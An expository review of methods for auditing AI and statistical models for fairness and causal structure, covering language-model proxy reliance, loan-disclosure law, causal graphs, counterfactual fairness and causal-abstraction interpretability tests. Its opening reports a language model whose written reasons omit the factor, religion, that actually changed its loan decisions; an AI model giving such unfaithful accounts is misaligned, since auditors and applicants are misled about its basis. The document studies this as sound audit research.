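In one test, adding a sentence about membership of a minority religion made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approve loans 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of responses, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the loan and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving it. An auditor who read only one of these responses would have seen a plausible argument about debt.

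Because a language model suggested the candidate factors, the search could find effects that no researcher had specified, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in hiring and an effect of formal writing. It also found race and gender effects known from earlier work. The hiring effects were small, mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and about a third of all detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The procedure can only find factors that a person or model has suggested. It also set aside many factors because the models cited them in their stated reasons, so those reasons can reveal some of what a model uses.

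In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five language models. They compared the features active when a model answered a question directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. Many features appeared in both cases. Removing these shared features when the model answered directly usually made its answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

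However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared features mattered. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average causal effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In case studies, the researchers also found causally important features that corresponded to nothing in the text. This evidence is weaker because it depends on automatically generated descriptions of what each feature represents. The main experiment compares internal features as the model answers, so it does not directly test whether the written reasons are true.

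### Whether reliance matches the evidence

Changing an input experimentally can show that a model relies on a proxy, but not whether the model relies on it too much. If postcode helped to predict default and no better information were available, some reliance on it would be statistically justified, though it might still be illegal or unethical. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured how much language models relied on proxies and how much they should have, given the evidence.

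Wu and Xiao simulated the patients, so they knew exactly what every field predicted. Each prompt described two patients and asked which should have priority. In the main experiment, each patient had twelve numerical fields. Eight always contributed to the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies whose values depended on a hidden group that never appeared in the prompt. Wu and Xiao could set how well the proxies predicted risk, including not at all. The prompt also included 80 example patients with their risk scores, from which a model could learn which fields mattered.

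To measure the model's reliance on the proxies, the researchers replaced one patient's proxy values with the values the patient would have had in the other group and changed nothing else. Reliance is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that patient. The researchers compared it with the reliance of a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 examples.

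When the proxies had no predictive value, the regression's reliance on them was zero on average, while the language models' reliance was between 21 and 29 points. Wu and Xiao then increased the proxies' predictive value in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For every point that the regression's reliance rose, the language models' reliance rose by only about 0.05 points on average. A repeated measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave a higher figure of 0.28, still far below 1.

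DeepSeek's model had a reliance on the proxies of 24 points when they were useless and 21 points when the regression's reliance was 23. The first figure is an error and the second is about right, although the model behaved in almost the same way both times. An audit that recorded only whether decisions changed would miss this difference.

The way the fields were displayed is part of the explanation. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four categories and labeled them either in order, from level 1 to level 4, or with arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information. The table gives reliance in percentage points for proxies that predicted nothing.

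| Model | Numbers | Ordered labels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All four models relied more on ordered labels than on arbitrary codes, though the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher value as a sign of greater need. If values also tend to be higher in one group, the models favour that group even without information about who belongs to it. Real fields such as credit tiers, income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores are ordered and tend to differ between groups.

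The models may have had no particular tendency to use proxies and may just have failed to learn which fields mattered. A judge who ignored the examples and added up all twelve numbers would produce the same main results, relying on the proxies when they were useless and not adjusting when they became useful. The regression also had an advantage, because Wu and Xiao gave it the correct form of the relationship and the amount of noise. The result is still not harmless, because the hidden group affected who was chosen.

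The field names also mattered. Without examples, labelling the proxies as neighbourhood and occupation measures instead of biomarkers lowered reliance by 7 to 21 points. Wu and Xiao attribute part of this drop to the names' meaning, since a high "community health index" suggests less need, and part may be caution that the models learned in training. Adding examples largely cancelled the effect in two models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reliance on the renamed proxies rose from about −1 to 19 points, and was still 16 points when the examples were built so that no proxy correlated linearly with risk.

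Reliance could differ widely even when accuracy was similar. In one comparison with six fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 27.3% of pairs wrongly with one set of examples and 25.8% with another, but its reliance changed from +10.1 points to −8.1. In one condition with twelve fields, the models' accuracies were within about two points of one another, while their reliance differed by almost 17. Accuracy rose as the proxies became more predictive, but mainly because the correct ranking had moved closer to the choices the models were already making. This shift accounted for 12 of the 15 points Qwen's model gained.

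Wu and Xiao also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital records of patients with diabetes, using two variables with no natural order, insurance type and source of admission, as proxies for race. Swapping them for values typical of the other racial group changed the model's choices by only 0.2 points. But when the researchers made insurance type predictive and changed it from a private insurer to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, the model's choices moved by 40 points. Under the true rule, they should have moved by about 10. The near-zero result therefore does not show that the model cannot use insurance type.

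In a check with six fields, the prompt stated the scoring rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it and its reliance on the proxies fell to zero. This fix is possible only when someone already knows how much each field should count, and then a language model is hardly necessary. For other cases, Wu and Xiao recommend reporting reliance next to a statistical reference, and replacing ordered labels with arbitrary ones to see whether reliance falls.

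### What a refused applicant can find out

Disclosure rules give applicants much less information than an auditor would want. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. In 2025, the official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation required those reasons to describe factors the lender had actually considered or scored. If a lender using model A refuses an applicant, the only such factor is debt. A notice based on observational Shapley values would wrongly list postcode as well.

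For scoring systems, the commentary accepted a method that lists the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear model, this produces the same ranking as interventional Shapley values. But the lender did not have to explain why a factor predicts repayment. In the commentary's example, a lender had to give the age of a car as a reason even if the applicant could not see how it related to creditworthiness. A lender using model B could therefore give postcode as its reason without revealing that postcode stood in for debt or was associated with ethnic group.

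In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that EU data protection law required the company to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which personal data the system had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For model B, that would mean telling applicants that they would have been approved at another address. For a score built from 25 weak clues, changing any one of them would usually not change the result, so a company that tested them one at a time could truthfully report that none had made a difference.

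## Writing down the causal assumptions

A lender that tells applicants it used their postcode still has to justify doing so, and the justification depends on why people in some postcodes default more often. Loan records are usually compatible with several explanations, and postcode may be a legitimate basis for a decision under some but spurious or discriminatory under others. A causal graph lets other people see and dispute what the lender has assumed, although it does not remove this uncertainty.

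### One set of records, two causal graphs

Suppose a lender in another city has made loans to 1,000 people and recorded each borrower's ethnic group, postcode and repayment.

| Ethnic group | Postcode | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Flagged | 120 | 36 |
| Minority | Not flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Majority | Flagged | 280 | 84 |
| Majority | Not flagged | 520 | 52 |

In both groups, 30% of borrowers in flagged postcodes default, compared with 10% elsewhere. The most accurate model of these records therefore predicts a 30% risk in flagged postcodes and 10% in the others. Adding ethnic group would not improve it.

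In the jobs graph, arrows run from ethnic group to postcode, from postcode to local jobs, and from local jobs to default. Flagged postcodes have few employers, and people who live there lose their income more often. If all 400 borrowers in flagged postcodes had lived elsewhere, 80 of the 180 defaults would not have happened.

In the wealth graph, postcode has no effect on default, so moving people to other postcodes would not prevent any defaults. Family wealth, which the lender did not record, affects both, and ethnic group affects both wealth and postcode. Suppose that 42% of borrowers from poorer families default, compared with 2% of the rest, and that 70% of borrowers in flagged postcodes and 20% elsewhere come from poorer families, whatever their ethnic group. The default rate is then 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 2% = 30% in flagged postcodes and 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10% elsewhere, as in the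 records.

| Question | Jobs graph | Wealth graph |
|---|---|---|
| Does living in a flagged postcode raise the risk of default? | Yes, by 20 points | No |
| Would a record of family wealth make postcode unnecessary? | No | Yes |
| If the lender refused flagged postcodes, would it treat equally risky people from the two groups alike? | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the numbers. In the wealth graph, 100 minority borrowers and 500 majority borrowers come from wealthier families and have a 2% risk of default. Of these borrowers, 36 in the minority (36%) and 84 in the majority (17%) live in flagged postcodes. Refusing applicants from those postcodes would turn away safe minority applicants more than twice as often as equally safe majority applicants. In the jobs graph, everyone the lender refused would have a 30% risk of default.

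Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that no test using only the joint distribution of the protected attribute, features, outcome and prediction can always determine whether the attribute influences the prediction in an unacceptable way. Their proof, like the wealth graph, relies on numbers that balance exactly. Without that balance, ethnic group would help to predict default within each kind of postcode. But the jobs graph could still be made to fit by adding an arrow from ethnic group to default, perhaps to represent discrimination by employers.

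The same problem affects a common fairness check, which compares a model's error rates between groups. Among borrowers who repaid, refusing flagged postcodes would have turned away 54% of the minority and 30% of the majority, whichever graph is correct. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model can have such gaps. If the features cause the outcome in the same way in every group, but some groups have more of the risky features, error rates will generally differ, and it makes more sense to compare people with the same features. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and the groups differ only in how common the disease is, a model that ignores group membership should have equal error rates, so a gap would be a warning sign.

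### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a fair prediction as one that would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, and Ŷ the prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction the model would have made if an intervention had set the attribute to a′. Calculating it takes three steps. The analyst uses what is known about the person to infer background factors that the graph leaves unexplained, changes the attribute, and then works out what would have followed for someone with the same background factors.

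In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than other people. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A member with X = 3 must have U = 2, and so would have had X = 2 as a non-member. An insurer that set premiums by X alone would charge this driver more than it would have charged them as a non-member, while one that used X − A, which equals U, would charge the same in both cases. Removing race from a model is the usual precaution, but here it makes a fair model unfair.

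A model is sure to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Postcode fails this condition in both lending graphs. Default does too, so even a perfect prediction of who will default would be unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept this. In their view, if members of one group lose their jobs because employers are prejudiced, and some of them default as a result, a fair lender should disregard that part of the risk. The lender might reply that it didn't create the prejudice but would bear the loss.

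Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex affected all of these, so a fair model could not use any recorded feature directly. They therefore assumed a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and inferred it from the scores. A simpler version used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for the hidden-variable model, and 0.918 for the simpler version. The two fair models were slightly less accurate, but accuracy was measured against grades that the researchers considered biased.

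Nobody can fully test the equations behind such a model, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe the untestable parts as conjectures, open to revision.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal part of counterfactual fairness adds little. Demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so checking it doesn't require a causal graph. According to Rosenblatt, counterfactually fair algorithms satisfy demographic parity, and a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies it counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple methods that kept the order of people within each group were fairer and more accurate than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

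*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a reply, rejects the equivalence in its title, and there are at least two reasons to doubt it. First, a mother's race is not an effect of her child's race, so a model could use it without breaking the rule about effects, and its predictions would still differ by race. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's race should then count as protected too, but noticing this requires knowing the causal graph. Second, demographic parity can hold without counterfactual fairness. The bank described earlier satisfied demographic parity while refusing keen applicants from one group and lukewarm applicants from the other, but a keen applicant would have received a different answer as a member of the other group. Rosenblatt's supposedly trivial change would have to alter which people the bank refused, so it would matter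 to them.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the protected attribute, but many people think some influences are acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap disappeared or slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual graph has an arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path from sex through choice of department to admission.

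The direct effect of sex in a given department d is

P(admitted | do(sex = male), do(department = d)) − P(admitted | do(sex = female), do(department = d)).

Holding the department fixed isolates the direct arrow. Whether the path through the department is also discrimination is a moral question. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if the attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. On what they call the sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy.

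These two views can lead to different verdicts on a lender that uses postcode. In the jobs graph, someone who considers local employment a fair basis for lending could call postcode resolving and pass the lender's model, while someone who blames housing discrimination for where people live would call postcode a proxy and fail it. The lender's defence is weaker in the wealth graph, where even someone who accepts decisions based on wealth should object to postcode, because ethnic group also affects postcode among people of the same wealth.

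*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a regulator could make these judgments official. The regulator lists the sensitive variables and their causes, so if religion is on the list, parents' religion is too. A bank can ask the regulator to allow other variables, such as salary, if it can show a business necessity. The bank's system counts as fair if, with the allowed variables fixed, changing the sensitive ones never changes an applicant's result.

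This test would miss some proxies. Suppose a bank's software uses social media data on which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the software takes the holidays as a separate input, so changing the entry for religion doesn't change them. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a statistical check on whether the remaining inputs reveal anything about the sensitive variables beyond what the allowed ones do. The check has to cover combinations of inputs. Men and women might own pets equally often, but if owning a pet goes with a high salary only among men, pet ownership and salary together reveal something about sex.

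### When experts disagree about the graph

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) lists three things experts can disagree about: which arrows exist, the hidden variables and how much of the variation they explain, and which paths are acceptable. A cautious lender might look for a model that is counterfactually fair under every graph experts propose, but each graph adds constraints, and with enough of them the only model left makes the same prediction for everyone.

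Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small amount of unfairness. A model f is approximately fair if, for every person and every graph on the list,

| f(x[A←a], a) − f(x[A←a′], a′) | ≤ ε,

so that changing the person's group would change the prediction by at most ε. When a graph gives only probabilities for what would have happened, the condition may fail with probability at most δ. The training procedure adds a penalty for each graph under which the model is too unfair, and raises the penalties until the condition holds.

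In the lending example, ethnic group affects postcode in both graphs, so a lender with only these records could achieve exact fairness only by giving everyone a predicted risk of 18%. If ε is five percentage points, the predictions with the lowest squared error are 21% for flagged postcodes and 16% for the others. Russell and colleagues found the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the law school records and the COMPAS data, and their models were usually more accurate than a constant prediction.

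Russell and colleagues object to building a fair model for each graph and averaging the results by how plausible each graph is, because the average could be very unfair to a particular person under every one of the graphs. A firm may also have to show a regulator the worst case. Russell and colleagues' own method, however, protects people only against the graphs on the list.

*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) combines the experts' graphs into one. Voting on each arrow separately can produce a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. Suppose one expert thinks that debt causes illness and illness causes job loss, another that illness causes job loss and job loss causes debt, and a third that job loss causes debt and debt causes illness. Each arrow has a majority, and together the arrows form a loop. Zennaro and Ivanovska cite a theorem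 that, with three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following: accept every combination of expert graphs, always avoid loops, decide each arrow only by the votes on that arrow without favouring either answer, and avoid simply copying one expert. They give up deciding each arrow separately and instead consider the arrows closest to the prediction first, skipping any that would complete a loop.

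In Zennaro and Ivanovska's invented example, two professors, Alice and Bob, each use a model to score PhD applicants. For two applicants who differ only in gender, Alice's model gives the woman 4.72 and the man 2.72, and Bob's gives them 3.34 and 2.84. Zennaro and Ivanovska pool the two models' graphs, delete gender and its effects, and average each professor's score over the deleted variables. Both applicants then get 3.02 from Alice's model and 2.31 from Bob's.

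The result is fair according to the pooled graph, but not according to Alice's. Alice thought that gender affected which department an applicant had studied in, but Bob did not. The arrow therefore lacked a majority and was left out of the pooled graph, so the final scores still depend on department. If Alice is right, a woman might have received a different score had she been a man. Zennaro and Ivanovska also describe a stricter ordering of the steps, which starts by removing every variable that any expert considers an effect of gender. In this example, that would also remove department and final mark, leaving little to distinguish applicants.

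### How far a verdict moves when an assumption weakens

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than testing whether the assumption is true. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applies it to fairness measurements. The paper considers three problems: the recorded outcome is a proxy for the outcome of interest, the records leave out part of the population, or the firm's own policies affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default. Of 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research, all had at least one of these problems and about 60% had all three.

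The method starts with a causal graph of the suspected problem and a number for its size, such as the share of people whose recorded outcome is wrong. A computer then searches all the causal models that fit both the graph and the records for the highest and lowest values the fairness measure could take.

Mistakes in the lender's repayment records affect some measures more than others. If the lender refuses everyone in a flagged postcode, it refuses 60% of the minority and 35% of the majority, whatever mistakes the records contain. Predictive parity instead compares the share of refused people in each group who would have defaulted, and the recorded share is 30% in both groups. If the lender had recorded 5% of all outcomes wrongly, and all 50 mistakes were defaults by minority borrowers in flagged postcodes recorded as repayments, the true minority figure would be 72%.

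Fawkes and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained three kinds of model on the 14 datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. In one test on the Adult dataset, they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the difference in error rates between groups then reached the largest value possible, so the original measurement could no longer rule out even the most extreme difference.

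Such bounds describe the worst case, and further assumptions can narrow them. With the COMPAS records, removing one arrow from the graph, which meant assuming that mistakes in recording reoffending did not depend on a person's other characteristics, was enough to determine one of the error rates exactly. That is useful if the assumption is true, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic one creates a false sense of security. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which one produces the conclusion. Demographic parity is robust partly because it ignores outcomes, so its robustness is not a reason to think it is the right measure.

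A model may be counterfactually fair under a causal graph that leaves out a common cause of two variables. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) provides tools for calculating how unfair such a model becomes as the influence of the missing cause grows, and applies them to the law school records and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

### Many mechanisms behind the same records

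In a broader argument about machine learning in science, McCormick (2026) writes in *Position* that scientists seldom observe the causes they care about. They observe what McCormick calls proxies, which are variables that those causes produce through some process of measurement. Many combinations of cause and measurement can produce the same proxies. A question about causes is identified if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer, and partially identified if the answers fall within a known range.

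The lender can work out from its records what share of borrowers in flagged postcodes default, but not how many defaults would disappear if those borrowers lived elsewhere. That number is 80 in the jobs graph and 0 in the wealth graph. If both explanations are partly true and nothing else links postcode to default, it is somewhere in between.

Both graphs predict the same proportions, so records of another million borrowers from the same city would not help choose between them. Suppose an analyst's procedure for choosing selects the jobs graph 70% of the time. It would still do so 70% of the time if the wealth graph were correct, because the records would look the same. McCormick proves that any procedure that gives a single answer must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two mechanisms.

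In the nineteenth century, many people thought that bad air caused epidemics. Smell, damp and poor drainage predicted disease, and the sanitary reforms the theory inspired often improved health. Germ theory was compatible with the same observations, because dirty water and crowding also spread microbes. Counting more cases in smelly districts could not have shown which theory was right. Researchers eventually settled the question by comparing households by water source and growing microbes in laboratories.

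McCormick simulated a similar contrast with Gregor Mendel's peas, training 60 small neural networks to predict the shape and colour of offspring from the appearance of the parents. When the training data contained only one type of cross, networks with nearly the best test scores still disagreed about a different cross, by 0.095 on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. When the data covered several types, with labels, the disagreement fell to 0.029. This is unsurprising, since the training data now included that cross, and it supports the claim that different data can help where more of the same would not. Greater agreement alone would not have shown that the networks were correct.

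McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should provide at least one of three things: the assumptions that identify it, a test whose results would differ between rival mechanisms, or a report of the mechanisms that remain possible. McCormick thinks language models make this more urgent because they can turn incompatible explanations into a single fluent story. How often they do so is an open question. One objection is that scientists can prefer the simplest explanation. McCormick replies that this preference is itself an identifying assumption and should be declared. Another objection is that useful science often proceeds on partial evidence. McCormick accepts this, provided that people describe the evidence as partial.

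This ambiguity differs from the multiplicity of predictors in a Rashomon set because it arises earlier, in how the world produced the inputs and outcomes. Either can occur without the other. In the earlier lending example, the causal graph was known, but models A and B were both fairly accurate. The new example has a single best model, which predicts 30% and 10%. Models trained by every lender in the city could agree on every borrower, and for the same reason, without providing any evidence about whether postcode affects default.

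### Whether race and sex can be causes

All of these methods treat race or sex as a variable that could have had a different value. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this is a mistake about what race and sex are. Causal graphs assume *modularity*, meaning that an intervention can change one causal relationship without changing the others. The formula for the direct effect of sex at Berkeley depends on this assumption because it holds everyone's department fixed and varies sex, as though sex would remain the same thing.

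Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would, because they take the same constitutive view of sex that Hu takes of race. If the pattern of who enters which field is part of being a woman or a man, a graph that removes it leaves only a bodily feature, comparable to having size 8 feet. Treating people differently for such a feature would be irrational, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social group and asking how the group's meaning would change if those features were different. Such diagrams might improve arguments about fairness, but they would not show a lender how to calculate a score.

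Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller ones, each of which may be possible even if nobody could do them all together. For example, experimenters who randomly assign names to job applications intervene on the race that employers perceive. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home, instead of the attribute itself.

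These replies answer the complaint that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. They are less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think that most interpretations of such experiments repeat the same mistake. In practice, they also fail to cover a lender whose model uses only postcode. That lender never perceives anyone's race, so changing the names on applications would not change its decisions, and it would pass the test even if it refused every applicant from the city's segregated districts.

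Pfohl and colleagues avoid the issue by including in their graphs unobserved factors that are more common in some groups than in others, instead of treating group membership as a cause. A lender could do the same by replacing the arrow from ethnic group to family wealth with one from past exclusion from home ownership, which affected some groups far more than others. The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's group to change, than for the choice between the jobs graph and the wealth graph. That choice depends on whether postcode affects default, and a person can change postcode by moving house.

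## Comparing models by intervention

Two models can agree on every recorded case and still differ in causal structure, which can mean either the causal relations a model assigns to the world or the inputs and intermediate results that determine its output. The jobs and wealth graphs differ in the first sense, because only the jobs graph implies that moving borrowers would prevent defaults. The two senses are separate, since a lender could accept the wealth graph and still use model B, which relies only on postcode. Testing a claim about the world requires changing something in borrowers' lives, whereas an auditor can test a claim about a model's computation just by editing its inputs or internal values.

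### Distances between causal graphs

The simplest way to compare two causal graphs is to count the pairs of variables for which an arrow is missing, extra or reversed. This count is called the structural Hamming distance. In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, Peters and Bühlmann (2013) object that it gives every wrong arrow the same weight, although some cause many more mistakes in predicting the effects of interventions than others.

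Their structural intervention distance compares a guessed graph with the true one. It is the number of ordered pairs of variables, X and Y, for which an analyst who trusted the guess could get P(Y | do(X = x)) wrong. The analyst works from observed data and adjusts for X's parents, which are the variables with arrows into X in the guessed graph:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over the possible values z of the parents. If Y is itself a parent of X, the analyst concludes that X has no effect on it.

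Suppose the wealth graph is correct and the lender now records family wealth. Without ethnic group, the graph has three variables, with arrows from wealth to postcode and to default. One analyst adds an arrow from postcode to default. Another reverses the arrow from wealth to postcode, so that postcode affects wealth and wealth affects default.

| Graph | Hamming distance | Intervention distance | Default rate if everyone lived in flagged postcodes | Default rate if nobody did |
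|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0 | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Extra arrow | 1 | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Reversed arrow | 1 | 3 | 30% | 10% |

The analyst who drew the extra arrow adjusts for wealth and finds that postcode makes no difference, so the mistake does no harm. Postcode has no parents in the reversed graph, so the other analyst adjusts for nothing and mistakes the recorded default rates of 30% and 10% for effects of postcode. That analyst is also wrong about the effects of postcode and wealth on each other, and so is wrong about three of the six ordered pairs.

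More records of these three variables could not show that the arrow is reversed, because both graphs have only one testable implication, that postcode and default are independent given wealth. When several graphs fit the data equally well, Peters and Bühlmann propose reporting the smallest and largest distances among them, which here are 0 and 3. A single reversed arrow can make more effects wrong when there are more variables. In Peters and Bühlmann's example with five variables, it makes 8 of the 20 effects wrong, which is the most that one wrong arrow can.

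Extra arrows never increase the distance as long as the guess contains all the true ones, so a graph that connects every pair of variables can have a distance of 0 while ruling out almost nothing. The distance also depends on which graph is the true one. If postcode did affect default and the analyst left that arrow out, the distance would be 1.

This makes the distance awkward for comparing two experts' graphs when nobody knows which is right. Averaging the distances in the two directions is one option, but *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that two graphs can then be further apart than the sum of their distances from a third. The count also gives every effect equal weight, whereas a lender may care only about the effect of postcode on default.

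### Combining rival graphs without an intervention

An analyst who can't intervene may still be able to favour some causal models over others. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling, 2026) combines estimates of the same effect from rival causal models. Many such models have a testable implication, for example that two variables are independent once a third is known. The analyst gives a model less weight the further the data depart from its implication.

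The method needs at least one model that is correct and testable, and the wrong models have to fail their tests. The models don't have to agree, and most of them can be wrong. In an example with one correct model and two that fail slightly, the error of the combined estimate is at most about 1/28 of the larger error of the two wrong models.

A wrong model can pass the test and distort the combined estimate. The jobs and wealth graphs fit the same records, so a test of whether ethnic group matters within a postcode would give them equal weight. Averaging the two graphs' answers would give an estimate that moving everyone out of flagged postcodes prevents 40 defaults, which is wrong under either graph. Bhattacharya and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that independence never arises because numbers happen to balance, as they do in the wealth graph. A lender unwilling to assume this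 would need evidence from people who moved.

### Testing a simple causal model of a network

Interventions on a model's own computation are much easier. Causal abstraction uses them to test whether a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explanations of computations as causal explanations, which have to show what would have happened if things had been different.

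*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that adds two-digit numbers. A simple causal model of this task adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If someone runs the simple model on 27 + 64 but sets the carry to 0, its value for 18 + 11, the answer becomes 81.

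Researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on both sums, copy the activations they think represent the carry in one run into the other run, and check whether the answer changes from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same answer. If their answers always match, the simple model counts as an abstraction of the network.

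*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) emphasises that the result of comparing models by intervention always depends on the alignment, which assigns each variable in the simple model to some part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when two models match under corresponding interventions, the match may not show where the network represents each variable.

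Often no single neuron represents a variable, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one or more of these coordinates. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects that the simple model predicts. This method lets researchers test hypotheses that they couldn't test by inspecting the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of a network that takes two pairs of objects and is trained to detect when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network's weights don't show whether it compares each pair separately.

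An auditor could use the same test to compare two lending networks. The simple model might calculate an applicant's debt burden from income and existing loans, then predict default from debt burden alone. If a network matches this model, copying the part aligned with debt burden from a high-debt applicant to a low-debt one should change the prediction to default, and copying the rest should change nothing. If one network passed this test and the other failed, that would be evidence that they compute their predictions differently, even if their predictions matched for every applicant on record.

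### Why flexible mappings fit too easily

Researchers train the alignment map to make the swaps succeed, so a success may reflect the map more than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can pass as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof's main further assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output. Under these conditions, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations, perform the algorithm's calculation, and select activations that produce the required answer.

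They also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete a sentence in which Kristi gives a mango to someone, where the context implies that the recipient is Juana. They took untrained language models with random weights and trained maps to align them with an algorithm for this task. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

One defence is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments weaken this defence, since the researchers measured accuracy on held-out cases. Restricting the maps is a better defence. In the largest model they tested, a complex map succeeded at every stage of training, but a linear one came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. However, networks seem to represent some information non-linearly, and linear maps would miss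 it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

Even linear maps can mislead, as the later paper by Sutter and colleagues shows. English verbs agree with their subject in number, not gender, so the subject's gender should not affect whether a competent language model produces "is" or "are". But the model's activations may differ between "man" and "woman" along one direction, and pushing them along an unrelated direction may make a plural verb more likely. A linear map can combine the two directions into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then also pushes the activations towards a plural verb, so gender appears to determine which verb the network produces. The paper calls such a coordinate a parasite feature.

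The researchers found this gender feature in a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations that are standard in the field. Nobody would seriously propose that feature, but the carry in addition is a serious hypothesis. In Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rotations had failed to locate a carry, and the more flexible maps appeared to succeed. When the researchers erased the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Networks can sometimes compensate for an erased part, so this does not prove that the model has no carry there. But maps of the same kind could use the supposed carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry never does.

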